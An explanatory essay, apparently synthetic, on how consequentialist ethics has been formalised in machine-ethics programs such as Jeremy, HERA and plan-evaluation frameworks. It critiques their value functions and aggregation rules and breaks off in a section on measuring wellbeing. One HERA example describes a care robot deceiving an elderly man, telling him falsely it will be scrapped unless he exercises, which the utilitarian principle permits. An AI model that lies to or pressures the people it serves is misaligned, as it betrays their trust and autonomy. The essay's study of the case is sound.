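# Formalising consequentialist ethics for machines, and what goes wrong

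## What consequentialism claims and what a formal version must specify

Consequentialism is a family of ethical theories which say that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its consequences. The kind of act and any promise the agent made beforehand matter only so far as they affect those consequences. The best-known member is act utilitarianism, which says the right act is the available one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. Wellbeing means how well a life, or a period of it, goes for the one who lives it. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classic form in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Consequentialism's main rivals are deontological theories, which judge acts by duties or rules, and virtue ethics, which starts from character.

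Suppose Ana has promised to meet a friend for lunch on time, and on the way she passes a stranger whose car has broken down. For a deontologist, the promise is itself a reason not to stop, even if other duties outweigh it. An act utilitarian considers only the effects of breaking it, such as the friend's irritation and perhaps some lost trust. On this view, Ana should stop if the stranger's relief outweighs those effects and her own trouble.

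Put like this, consequentialism looks like a computation that lists the options, scores each one and chooses the one with the highest score. Several people in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines behave acceptably towards people, have therefore expected it to be the easiest ethical theory to program.

### Bentham's arithmetic

The idea of doing ethics by addition is much older than computers. Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) starts from hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Bentham then lists seven circumstances that fix the value of a pleasure or a pain:

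- its intensity
- its duration
- its certainty or uncertainty
- its propinquity or remoteness, meaning how soon it will come
- its fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow
- its purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not follow
- its extent, the number of people who feel it

The procedure starts with one of the people whose interests the act affects most directly. It adds up the pleasures and the pains that the act brings this person, at first and later on, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. After doing the same for everyone else affected, it adds up the net gains and subtracts the net losses. A surplus of pleasure means the act has a good tendency for the community as a whole, and a surplus of pain means a bad one.

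Bentham's criteria already contain much of the modern rule. Certainty is a probability, extent becomes a sum over people, and propinquity is an early form of the economist's discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than present ones. Fecundity and purity are not needed as separate criteria once the calculation includes an act's later effects, and Bentham partly concedes this when he remarks that strictly they belong to the act and not to the pleasure. But he does not supply a unit of intensity, or a rate at which intensity trades against duration. He defends his method by arguing that people already value property this way, since the price of an estate varies with how long the owner will have it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. Yet he admits that they never consider the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on how each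 owner uses it.

### The five ingredients

Two centuries later, Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, set out what a robot would need in order to reason along these lines: a way of describing the situation, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting the situation that each action would produce, and a method of evaluating that situation. This list treats each act as if it had a single outcome. Most acts have several possible outcomes, and evaluating an outcome involves both judging how each person fares and combining those judgements. A full specification therefore has five parts:

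1. The available acts. Call the set of them *A*, and any one of them *a*.
2. The possible outcomes. Call the set *O*, and any one of them *o*.
3. The probabilities. *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that outcome *o* comes about if the agent does *a*.
4. A value function. *V*(*o*) is a number for how good outcome *o* is. In a utilitarian theory it depends only on *u*₁(*o*), *u*₂(*o*) and so on, the wellbeing of person 1, person 2 and everyone else in that outcome.
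5. An aggregation rule. *G* turns the many numbers for individuals into the one number *V*(*o*). For act utilitarianism *G* is plain addition.

The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

EV(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *V*(*o*), where *V*(*o*) = *G*(*u*₁(*o*), *u*₂(*o*), …, *u*ₙ(*o*))

Here Σ means "add up over every *o* in *O*", and *n* is the number of individuals. The general rule is to choose the act *a* in *A* with the greatest EV(*a*).

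An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose driving on has a value of 0. If Ana stops and gets the car started, the stranger gains 10 units of wellbeing. Whether or not she succeeds, stopping means the friend loses 3 units and Ana loses 1. With a 0.6 chance of success, the expected value of stopping is 0.6 × (10 − 3 − 1) + 0.4 × (−3 − 1) = 2, so Ana should stop. With a 0.3 chance it is −1, so she should drive on. Stopping is the better choice whenever the chance is above 0.4. The theory does not supply the probabilities or wellbeing values that Ana needs for this calculation.

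A formal version must also specify which acts are available. J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973) that defends the theory, counts any act the agent would do if he chose to, including doing nothing. Bringing a dead man back to life would be better than helping his dependants with money, but it is not an available act. Ana could also phone a garage for the stranger and drive on, which might be better than both of her other options. A program that never generates that act will choose between the other two, even if phoning is best.

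If Ana knew exactly what would follow from each act, the value function *V* would only need to rank the outcomes. When she is uncertain, *V* must also measure how much better one outcome is than another. A ranking of three outcomes does not settle whether the middle one is better than an even chance of the best or the worst, because that depends on how far apart the three are in value.

Smart tried to get round this by replacing probabilities with numbers of people. If an act gives Smith a 4/5 chance of enjoying an ice-cream and a 1/5 chance of toothache, we are to imagine four people just like Smith eating ice-cream and a fifth with toothache, and ask whether we prefer that scene to the alternative. This assumes that a risk to one person is worth the same as the corresponding distribution of outcomes across five, and it requires knowing the probabilities. Smart conceded that nobody knows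 them for most of the events that matter in moral life, such as the outbreak of a war. He thought that utilitarianism would lack a secure theoretical basis until someone produced an adequate theory of objective probability, and that the same was true of ordinary prudence.

Maximising expected value can also mean choosing the act that is less likely to turn out best. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook co-written by the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell, compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The expected numbers of lives saved are 100 and 75, so the rule selects the first act, although the second is much more likely to turn out better.

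Some utilitarians hold that rightness depends on what actually happens, not on what the agent could expect. In an example from the same chapter, a doctor treats a patient's chronic runny nose with a remedy that cures one time in a hundred and otherwise kills. The patient recovers, so the doctor acted rightly if judged by actual consequences, but recklessly if judged by expected ones. Smart suggested keeping the word "right" for the act that does produce the best results and calling the act with the best prospects "rational". A machine has to choose before the results are known, so it can only compute which act is rational.

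### How the variants differ

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. Most pairs are logically independent, so a theorist can drop one claim and keep the rest. For example, an objection to hedonism doesn't affect a consequentialist who is not a hedonist. Sinnott-Armstrong's most extreme example is the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. This theory is absurd, but it is consequentialist on a broad definition because it makes rightness depend only on consequences. It would also be far easier to program than any serious rival, so the ease of programming a theory is no evidence that its value function is good.

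Consequentialists differ over what the numbers *u* measure. A hedonist counts pleasure and pain. A preference utilitarian counts how far people get what they prefer. Suppose that the stranger would be happier back on the road, but would still rather wait for a mechanic than let someone he does not know touch the engine. The hedonist keeps the 10, while the preference utilitarian has to lower it, perhaps to below zero. Others also count goods such as knowledge or friendship.

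The aggregation rule can change too. Gips writes the general form as a weighted sum, which multiplies each person's wellbeing by a weight before adding. Equal weights give utilitarianism. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. In Ana's place, an egoist drives on, because stopping lowers her own wellbeing by 1 unit and the stranger's gain has no weight. Giving larger weights to people who are badly off is one response to the complaint that an action can raise the total by harming an unlucky few.

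On the total view, one population is better than another if its sum of wellbeing is greater. The average view divides that sum by the number of people. Both views rank Ana's options the same way, because the same three people exist whatever she does. They can disagree when an act affects how many people there will be. Smart asks his readers to compare a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million, all equally happy. On the total view the larger universe is twice as good, and on the average view the two are equal. Smart preferred the larger one and admitted that he did not know how to argue with anyone who felt otherwise.

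Other variants keep all five ingredients and change the last step. Maximising utilitarianism counts only the best act as right. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the case of Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at a still greater one. A maximiser has to call the first two options equally "wrong", even though the second saves 999 people. Satisficing utilitarianism counts an act as right if it produces enough wellbeing, and is also used to save computation. Its defenders need a non-arbitrary threshold for "enough", and must explain why an agent who has met it may not block further good for no reason. Scalar utilitarianism, which according to the same chapter is now more popular among leading utilitarians, drops the threshold and ranks acts from better to worse.

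According to rule utilitarianism, an act is right if it conforms to the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, even if breaking them in a particular case would do more good. *Types of Utilitarianism* therefore does not count rule utilitarianism as a form of consequentialism.

### Criterion, procedure and two kinds of machine

Everything so far concerns a criterion of rightness, that is, what makes an act right. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose, and it need not mention the criterion. Bentham wanted people to keep his calculation in view, but did not expect them to go through it before every moral judgement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sinnott-Armstrong gives the example of an investment, which is good because of its total return, although the best way to choose one may be to buy an index fund.

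Utilitarians have practical reasons for separating their criterion of right action from their everyday decision procedure. Calculation takes time, and people get it wrong, often in their own favour. Smart describes a man who has informally promised to take the worse paid of two jobs, and who may well underestimate the harm of breaking his word. He may come closer to the utilitarian answer by following the ordinary rule about promises. Multi-level utilitarianism keeps utilitarianism as the criterion but uses familiar rules for everyday decisions. Single-level utilitarianism uses the utilitarian formula for both, and *Types of Utilitarianism* reports no known defenders of it.

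Yet a program that calculates EV(*a*) for every act and then performs the act with the highest value is a single-level utilitarian. Some objections to being one are weaker for a machine, because it adds quickly and need not favour itself. The danger of miscalculation remains, because much of it comes from bad estimates, which faster addition does not correct.

A designer can also apply the criterion in advance, find the rules that work out best and build only those into the machine. The philosopher James Moor has names for the two designs. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) defines an implicit ethical agent as a machine with ethical considerations in its design, usually to do with safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns pilots of the approaching ground. An explicit ethical agent identifies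 and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor also describes a weaker category, ethical impact agents, which covers anything whose actions have ethical consequences, and a stronger one, full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will as normal adult humans do. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the scheme in the light of the European Union's AI Act.

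Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. A machine that looks up its act in a table of answers is implicit, but one that updates a single probability before consulting the table is already slightly explicit. The distinction is still useful when something goes wrong. An engineer can check which of the five ingredients was at fault in an explicit consequentialist agent. If the agent is implicit, its designer did any such calculation in advance, so the engineer can't inspect it in the machine.

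### Two expectations

The statistician I. J. Good thought consequentialism was well suited to machines. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson later thought so too, and wrote a program modelled on Bentham's approach. In *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) begin by asking whether ethics can be computed at all, and offer act utilitarianism as a well-known theory that supports the view that it can. They grant that the arithmetic requires information about the pleasure and displeasure of everyone concerned, but point out that a human would need the same information to follow the theory. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a roboticist similarly concludes from practice that a robot with consequentialist ethics seems possible to build, but that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties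 or has virtues.

Critics reply that the numbers do not exist. Gips saw a "tremendous problem of measurement", because nobody knows how to predict wellbeing in a form that can be added, or even compared, across people. He agreed that consequentialist theories might seem the most "scientific" at first glance, but he thought that deontological theories offered more hope. *Utilitarianism*, a chapter of the textbook *Ethics for A-Level*, compares winning a sporting trophy with going on a first holiday and suggests that even within a single life, pleasures so different may have no common measure. If so, the Andersons' reply shows only that humans and machines face the same problem.

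Other critics object to consequentialism's verdicts. In the Transplant case, a surgeon can save five patients by secretly killing a sixth person for his organs, and act utilitarianism seems to require it. Better measurement might one day answer Gips's objection, but it would not answer this one, because the outcomes are stipulated and most people still reject the verdict.

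## Programs that select the act with the best consequences

The Andersons wrote their program with the computer scientist Chris Armen and called it Jeremy. It applies the hedonistic form of act utilitarianism. In its full form, the algorithm needs three numbers for each person an act affects. Intensity runs from 2 for great pleasure to −2 for great displeasure. Duration is a length of time, for example in days, and probability is the chance that the person will have the feeling at all. The algorithm multiplies the three numbers for each person and adds up the results:

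Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), added up over everyone affected

The program computes a total for each act, and the act with the highest total is the right one. If several acts tie for the highest total, they are equally right.

Suppose Ben has one free Saturday before he goes away for two weeks. He can throw a party for himself and his flatmates, Carla and Dev, or try to fix the flat's weak heating. Ben and Carla would love a party and Dev would mildly dislike it. Ben would not enjoy the repair, but if it works, Carla and Dev will be a little more comfortable for ten days. With invented numbers, the sums are:

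| | Party | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Carla | 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Dev | −1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 × 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Total | 2.7 | 9.2 |

So Ben should fix the heating. Jeremy itself would recommend the party, because the working program leaves out duration. According to Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, the user chooses one of five descriptions of each person's pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three descriptions of its likelihood. The program converts the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Without the durations the party still scores 2.7, but the repair falls to −0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.2. The theory and the facts about the flat are the same in both calculations, so the wrong answer comes from the simplified formula. (The choice of scale can change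 the verdict too.)

The formula uses a separate probability for each person, whereas the general rule for expected value uses the probability of each whole outcome. This makes no difference for a sum, because the expected total is the same whether or not people's fortunes are linked. It would matter for an aggregation rule that also considers how equally each outcome treats people. Suppose Carla and Dev each have an even chance of staying warm. Their separate probabilities don't show whether they will stay warm or cold together, or whether exactly one of them will stay warm, which would always leave them unequal. A designer who wanted such a rule would have to collect different inputs as well as change the last line of the program.

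Anderson and colleagues gave three reasons why an ideal version of Jeremy might follow the theory better than a person does. It would do the arithmetic strictly where people only estimate, it would be impartial, and it would consider all the possible acts. Jeremy as built has only the first advantage in full. Its user types in the acts, so Jeremy can't score an act that Ben hasn't thought of. Ben can also favour himself by overstating his own enjoyment. The Andersons imagined an adviser that would prompt people to consider better acts than those they had in mind, but such a program would need to generate acts and predict their effects itself.

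The team soon moved on from Jeremy. They wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, complete and practical, and to agree with expert ethicists' intuitions. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism failed only the last requirement, since it can permit killing one person to save five. They turned to a theory with several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override, and used machine learning to infer from ethicists' verdicts which duty should take priority. They still considered intensity, duration and the number of people affected, as in hedonistic act utilitarianism, but now used them to measure how far an act satisfies or violates a duty.

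### Principles written in logic

Jeremy does not represent how an act causes its effects. The user enters only the result for each person. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia wanted a program that works out the effects from a description of the situation (*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, 2017). They objected that earlier programs often attached the moral answer directly to the act, so each new dilemma needed a new program.

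Their framework has four parts. One describes the available acts and what changes when an agent performs them, and another traces which events follow from which. These two contain no ethics. A model of "the Good" then gives each event a weight, and a model of "the Right" uses the weights to judge the acts. The weight of an event depends on how many people it involves, how much the designer values the group they belong to, and how important the value or right at stake is. The program multiplies these three numbers and subtracts the products for bad effects from those for good ones. An act's weight is the sum of the weights of its consequences.

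The framework contains five consequentialist principles. Each forbids certain acts and permits the rest:

- The first forbids an act that has bad consequences and no good ones.
- The principle of least bad consequence forbids an act if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of some other act.
- The principle of benefits versus costs forbids an act with a negative weight.
- Act utilitarianism forbids an act if some other act has a greater weight.
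- Rule utilitarianism forbids an act if it falls under a rule and the weights of all the acts under that rule add up to less than zero.

Berreby and colleagues tested these on a case in which a doctor must choose among three experimental treatments for a disease that is very hard to live with. The table shows the outcomes for 100 patients on each treatment and the treatment's score under two models of the Good.

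| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged | Score if the value is helpfulness | Score if the value is the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the helpfulness model, a cure counts as good, a death as bad, and an unchanged patient as neither. Act utilitarianism then permits only Gamma. In the rights model, any event that involves people without violating the right to life counts as good, so an unchanged patient counts as much as a cured one. The score becomes the number of survivors minus the number of deaths, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. Both models use the same rule for choosing an act, so the different results come entirely from the value function.

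Thirty of Gamma's 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills. This does not change how act utilitarianism evaluates Gamma, because the sum already includes the deaths.

The rule utilitarian program puts all three treatments under one rule, "uncertain cures", and in the helpfulness model their weights add up to 20. The program therefore permits all three, including Alpha, which kills more people than it cures. Rule utilitarians usually look for the best set of rules, whereas the program only checks that a single rule does no net harm. A rule utilitarian could reject its verdict on Alpha without giving up the theory.

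### HERA

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, built a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents" and installed it on a robot named Immanuel. HERA applies several ethical principles at once. If they all permit an act, more people are likely to accept it. If they conflict, the robot can pause and ask a human.

The HERA library represents a dilemma as a causal agency model, which gives each act and consequence a true-or-false variable and a whole-number utility. The model also contains equations that fix which consequences follow from which acts, and a list of what the agent intends. HERA's utilitarian principle permits an option if no other option has a higher total utility.

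In one HERA example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. The five deaths have a utility of −5 and the five people's survival +5, while the one death has −1 and that person's survival +1. Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the utilitarian principle permits only throwing the switch. In another example, a care robot can get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5, so the lie scores 4. Honesty scores −5 because it leaves him unhealthy, so the utilitarian principle permits only the lie. HERA's version of the principle of double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is a bad means to a good end.

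HERA can represent a robot's uncertainty about what people value. Suppose the robot can either bake a cake or kill three people, and does not know whether cakes or deaths are good. Lindner and colleagues give it four models, one for each combination of good and bad, with a probability of 0.25 each. A cake is worth 1 or −1, and three deaths are worth 3 or −3. When the robot sees someone praise a cake or condemn a death, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, assuming that people praise good things and condemn bad ones 80% of the time.

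When the robot sees someone praise a cake, its probability that cakes are good rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but its probability that baking is permissible on the utilitarian principle stays at 0.5. The deaths matter more than the cake whether each is good or bad, so which act is better depends only on whether deaths are good. When the robot then sees someone condemn a death, its probability that baking is permissible rises to 0.8.

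Unlike expected value, this measure adds up the probabilities of the models in which an act comes out best and ignores how much worse the act is in the others. An act with an 80% chance of being slightly better and a 20% chance of being disastrous would score 0.8, even though its expected value could be lower than the alternative's. A designer who wants a consequentialist robot would have to add a calculation of expected value.

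HERA also needs someone to build its models. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that updating the robot's beliefs about values is one step towards removing it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that a HERA agent cannot modify its causal graphs when it encounters new information or a new environment. Juno, a later re-implementation of HERA that appears in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), still works from a list of common-sense causal relations, such as that if someone turns the lights on, the lights will be on.

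### The robot in the burning building

These HERA models judge one act at a time. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends such principles to plans, which are sequences of acts. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) also evaluates plans, and it proves general results about the principles.

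They work in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. A state is the set of changeable facts that are true at a given moment, such as that the building is on fire. The starting point is *s*₀, and Π is the set of admissible plans, which the robot can carry out and which reach a goal the designers assume is acceptable. An ethical principle is a function that selects the permissible plans from Π.

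Two of the principles use a number, goodness(*π*), for how good the state is at the end of plan *π*:

- **Utilitarianism** permits a plan if no other plan ends in a better state: {*π* ∈ Π : goodness(*π*) ≥ goodness(*π*′) for all *π*′ ∈ Π}.
- **Hedonism** permits a plan if it ends in a better state than the one at the start: {*π* ∈ Π : goodness(*π*) > goodness(∅)}, where ∅ is the empty plan.

The other three use a list of harmful facts, each written *φ*, and need no numbers. The notation state(*π*) ⊢ *φ* means that *φ* is true at the end of the plan *π*, and ⊬ means that it is not. A harm is avoidable if at least one admissible plan ends without it.

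- **No New Harm** permits a plan if it ends without any avoidable harm that was absent at the start: {*π* ∈ Π : for every harmful *φ* with state(*s*₀) ⊬ *φ*, either state(*π*) ⊬ *φ*, or state(*π*′) ⊢ *φ* for all *π*′ ∈ Π}.
- **Remove Harm** permits a plan if it ends without any avoidable harm that was present at the start. The formula is the same except that it covers every harmful *φ* with state(*s*₀) ⊢ *φ*.
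- **Harm Avoidance** permits a plan if it ends without any avoidable harm at all. The formula covers every harmful *φ*, whether or not it was true at *s*₀.

The name "hedonism" is misleading, because this principle does not mention pleasure and works with any measure of goodness. It closely resembles Berreby and colleagues' principle of benefits versus costs, but theirs also permits an act whose benefits and costs are equal.

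In the main example, a fire starts on the top floor of a building full of employees. The robot can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, in any order. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows until the robot puts the fire out.

Limarga and colleagues first measure goodness by the number of employees who escape injury. Utilitarianism then permits every plan that begins with evacuation, even one in which the robot evacuates everyone and leaves the building to burn. To give weight to the building, they then combine a penalty for injuries with a reward for extinguishing the fire. Under this measure, the robot may evacuate the employees and extinguish the fire in either order, with or without a call at the end. Some employees get hurt if it extinguishes the fire first, but with these weights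 the reduced damage to the building exactly offsets their injuries. They ask when it is acceptable to let someone get hurt to prevent severe damage, but do not propose how much damage should count as equal to an injury.

The third version avoids setting a rate for trading safety against damage to the building. It ranks plans on safety first and compares damage only among the safest. The robot must then evacuate and extinguish, in that order, and may call afterwards. This fits most people's view of the case, but it also means that no amount of damage to a building can outweigh even a slight injury.

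"Hedonism" permits nothing in any of the three versions. With the first measure, nobody is injured at the start, so no plan can improve on that.

The harm-based principles can also leave the robot without a permissible plan. If the only harm on the list is injury to employees, Harm Avoidance permits the plans that begin with evacuation, and if it is damage to the building, those that begin with fighting the fire. If both are on the list, it permits nothing, because each harm is avoidable but no plan avoids both. Utilitarianism always permits at least one plan when the number of plans is finite, because at least one has the highest utility, even if all of them are terrible.

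This seems to be an advantage for a robot that has to act, since doing nothing is also a choice, for example in a burning building. But an empty list shows that every available plan involves a harm that some other plan would have avoided, which the utilitarian answer does not show. A designer might want the robot to call a human in that case.

### Fifteen properties

Limarga and colleagues then tested each principle for 15 properties. They drew the first eight from the ethics literature and adapted the last seven from social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of making choices. In the table, UT stands for utilitarianism, HE for "hedonism", NH for No New Harm, RH for Remove Harm and HA for Harm Avoidance.

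| Property | What it requires | Principles that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Plans that end in the same state get the same verdict | All five |
| Maximal welfare | No plan is better than a permissible one | UT |
| Aggregationism | Any plan at least as good as a permissible one is permissible | UT, HE |
| Independence | A plan's verdict does not depend on the alternatives | HE |
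| Beneficence | A permissible plan leaves things better than at the start | HE |
| Positive responsibility | Plans that make the same new facts true get the same verdict | NH |
| Negative responsibility | Plans that leave the same old facts true get the same verdict | RH |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan that ends with the same harms or only some of them | NH, RH, HA |
| Consistency preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permissible | UT |
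| Iteration | Applying the principle again to the permissible plans changes nothing | All five |
| Cut | Removing only forbidden plans never makes a permissible plan forbidden | All five |
| Aizerman | Removing only forbidden plans never makes a forbidden plan permissible | UT, HE |
| Chernoff | Removing any other plans never makes a permissible plan forbidden | All five |
| Sen | If two sets share a permissible plan, any plan permissible in their overlap is permissible in both sets | All five |
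| Arrow | If a permissible plan survives when the set shrinks, the permissible plans are exactly the surviving ones | All five |

The published results for "hedonism" are inconsistent. The theorem lists only four properties for it, all ethical ones: consequential equivalence, aggregationism, independence and beneficence. The summary table in the same paper adds six from social choice theory, for a total of ten. The longer list must be right, because the principle compares each plan with a fixed starting point, so adding or removing other plans cannot change the result. The paper's discussion also fits the longer list.

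The harm-based principles lack the Aizerman property for the same reason that they can forbid every available plan. Suppose there are only two plans, one that leads to injury and one that leads to damage. Harm Avoidance forbids both because each harm is avoidable. If the plan that leads to damage is no longer possible, the injury cannot be avoided, so the plan that leads to injury becomes permissible, although it has not changed.

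Limarga and colleagues hope that tests like these can show whether a formal version of a principle is faithful to the original, but the tests are too weak to show this for utilitarianism. The proofs work for any goodness function, so a robot that maximised the number of goats in Texas would pass all ten tests that utilitarianism passes. Consequential equivalence, which requires the same verdict on plans with the same end state, does not imply impartiality, the requirement to count everyone equally, although Limarga and colleagues hold that it does. A robot that considered only its owner's wellbeing would also satisfy consequential equivalence. Limarga and colleagues have formalised the last step of utilitarianism, choosing the best, without the parts that specify whose good counts and how to add it up.

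### A rescue agent that looks one step ahead

The programs described so far judge acts or plans in advance. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) presents a utilitarian agent that can change its plan while carrying it out. The agent drives a rescue vehicle on a simulated 20-by-20 grid with five victims, some hazard zones and a safe haven. The vehicle holds two people. A user assigns the agent one victim to rescue, and any victim the vehicle does not reach within 45 time units dies.

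When the agent comes within five cells of another victim who is outside the hazard zones, it considers a detour. It works out the state *s*′ in which it has just picked that victim up, and makes the detour if *s*′ has a higher utility than the present state. The utility is:

*U*(*s*′) = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

A detour of five moves over safe ground therefore raises the utility by 50 − 5 = 45, unless somebody dies on the way. The calculation ends at the pickup, so if the assigned victim dies a few moves later because of the detour, the loss of 100 doesn't affect the decision.

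The experiment ran this agent and four others through 1,000 random scenarios twice, once with a penalty of five extra units of time for each move into a hazard zone and once without it. With the penalty, the utilitarian agent rescued substantially more people than an "amoral" agent that only followed its orders, but it reached the assigned victim least often of all five agents. Without the penalty, it completed 63.3% of the assigned rescues, while the amoral agent completed all of them.

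A "dutiful" agent uses the same utility formula but refuses detours to victims in hazard zones, steers around those zones, and accepts a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. When hazards caused delays, it completed 81.2% of the assigned rescues and rescued more people on average than any other agent, including the one whose only aim was to raise utility.

The trouble here is that the agent looks no further than the next pickup. If it had compared whole missions, and had the same information, it could have chosen any route that the dutiful agent took. It would then have done at least as well by its own measure, though it would have needed more computation. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that the results reveal the limitations of "purely utilitarian reasoning", which is too broad a lesson to draw from such a short-sighted agent. The constraints worked partly as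 a substitute for foresight, much as a utilitarian might advise people who are bad at predicting the effects of breaking promises to keep them. Better foresight would not fix a different problem, which is that the formula has no term for the assignment. If the agent could save only one of two victims, which one it had agreed to rescue would not affect its choice.

### What the programs take as given

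In all of these programs, a person supplies the outcomes and the numbers, or the rules that produce them. Jeremy's user types in the acts, the people and the estimates. Berreby and colleagues wrote the survival rates and the weights into the code, and call the choice of weights "nontrivial". HERA's modellers decide that a false belief is worth −1 and good health 5. If they had given the false belief −11, the lie would have scored −6 and the robot would have had to be honest. Limarga and colleagues assume a goodness function, a list of harms and a complete description of what each action does. The rescue agent predicts more for itself, but only inside a simulation whose rules it knows, and its designers set the value of a rescue at 100 and of a unit of time at 1.

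The programs do show that the last step is easy to automate and useful to write out. The code exposed the difference between the two models of the Good in the medical case, and the exact tie in the burning building. They do not show that a machine could apply the theory to a situation nobody had prepared for it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) places most of the difficulties it lists for consequentialist machines in the earlier steps: identifying the consequences and deciding where to stop, putting a number on them, and calculating the result in time.

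### Which theory is easiest to automate

Limarga and colleagues, citing the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, call consequentialism the dominant approach in machine ethics. They think it dominates because it is more intuitive and easier to compute. But the survey lists 15 systems as deontological and only nine as consequentialist, and classes HERA and Berreby and colleagues' framework as hybrids. These counts date from 2020, and even current counts would be weak evidence of how easy a theory is to compute, since researchers may choose a theory because they think it is true.

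Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, argues that Kant's theory is the most natural one to automate. Singh's program tests maxims. A maxim consists of the circumstances, an act and a goal, such as "When I need cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan to get some easy money". Kant's Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a maxim that could not work as a universal law. Singh interprets this to mean that a maxim is wrong if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted it. Singh used about 100 lines of code to add the formula to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle, a program that checks and finds proofs.

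The program needs very few facts to prove that lying is wrong. A lie works only if someone believes it. If everyone lied about a certain matter, nobody would believe what anyone said about it, so the maxim would be self-defeating. A joke can also be false, but it works even if nobody believes it, and the program proves that joking is permissible.

Singh objects that consequentialism needs far more knowledge of the world than an ethics based on maxims. A consequentialist machine must know the state of the world before and after each consequence. The data and computation it needs grow with the number of people affected, while a maxim stays the same size however many people the act affects.

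This is a good argument that a utilitarian machine needs more facts than Singh's proof does. The proof also relies on a prediction, that universal lying would destroy trust, but that one generalisation covers many lies. A utilitarian care robot has to predict how each particular lie will affect Mr Smith and everyone who hears about it.

However, the Kantian program also starts from a situation that a person has prepared. Singh gives the example of a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Before the program can run, something has to turn the scene into a maxim and decide whether to include the hospital. The hospital is relevant because shrapnel would probably hit the civilians inside, so the machine needs to predict a consequence to write the maxim. How the situation is described can also decide the verdict. In another of Singh's examples, a maxim of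 lying for easy money only when one is called John Doe passes the test because hardly anyone has that name. Singh says that translating real situations into maxims is an open problem.

Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, added to HERA the Kantian principle that one must never treat people merely as means. HERA checks this principle against a causal model of the situation, as it does the utilitarian principle. Berreby and colleagues' version of the Kantian principle needs a list of the agent's aims as well as the act's consequences. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that rule-based theories have difficulties too, since every exception makes a rule longer and rules can conflict.

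The claim that consequentialism is easiest to automate is therefore true of its rule for choosing between acts, which only compares totals, but doubtful for a complete machine, because supplying the facts is harder than comparing the totals. Singh's program has one clear advantage here, since it can forbid a lie without putting a number on anyone's wellbeing, whereas Jeremy cannot compare two acts until someone has decided how much pleasure a score of 2 represents.

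## Measuring wellbeing on a numerical scale

Jeremy's scale of pleasure runs from −2 to 2. Suppose an act would certainly put one person through five days of torment and give eleven other people one mildly pleasant day each. In the full formula, which includes duration, the torment scores 5 × −2 = −10 and the pleasant days score 11 × 1 = 11. The total is 1, so the act ranks above doing nothing, which scores 0. If a day of torment scored −50 instead, the total would be −250 + 11 = −239, and the act would rank below doing nothing.

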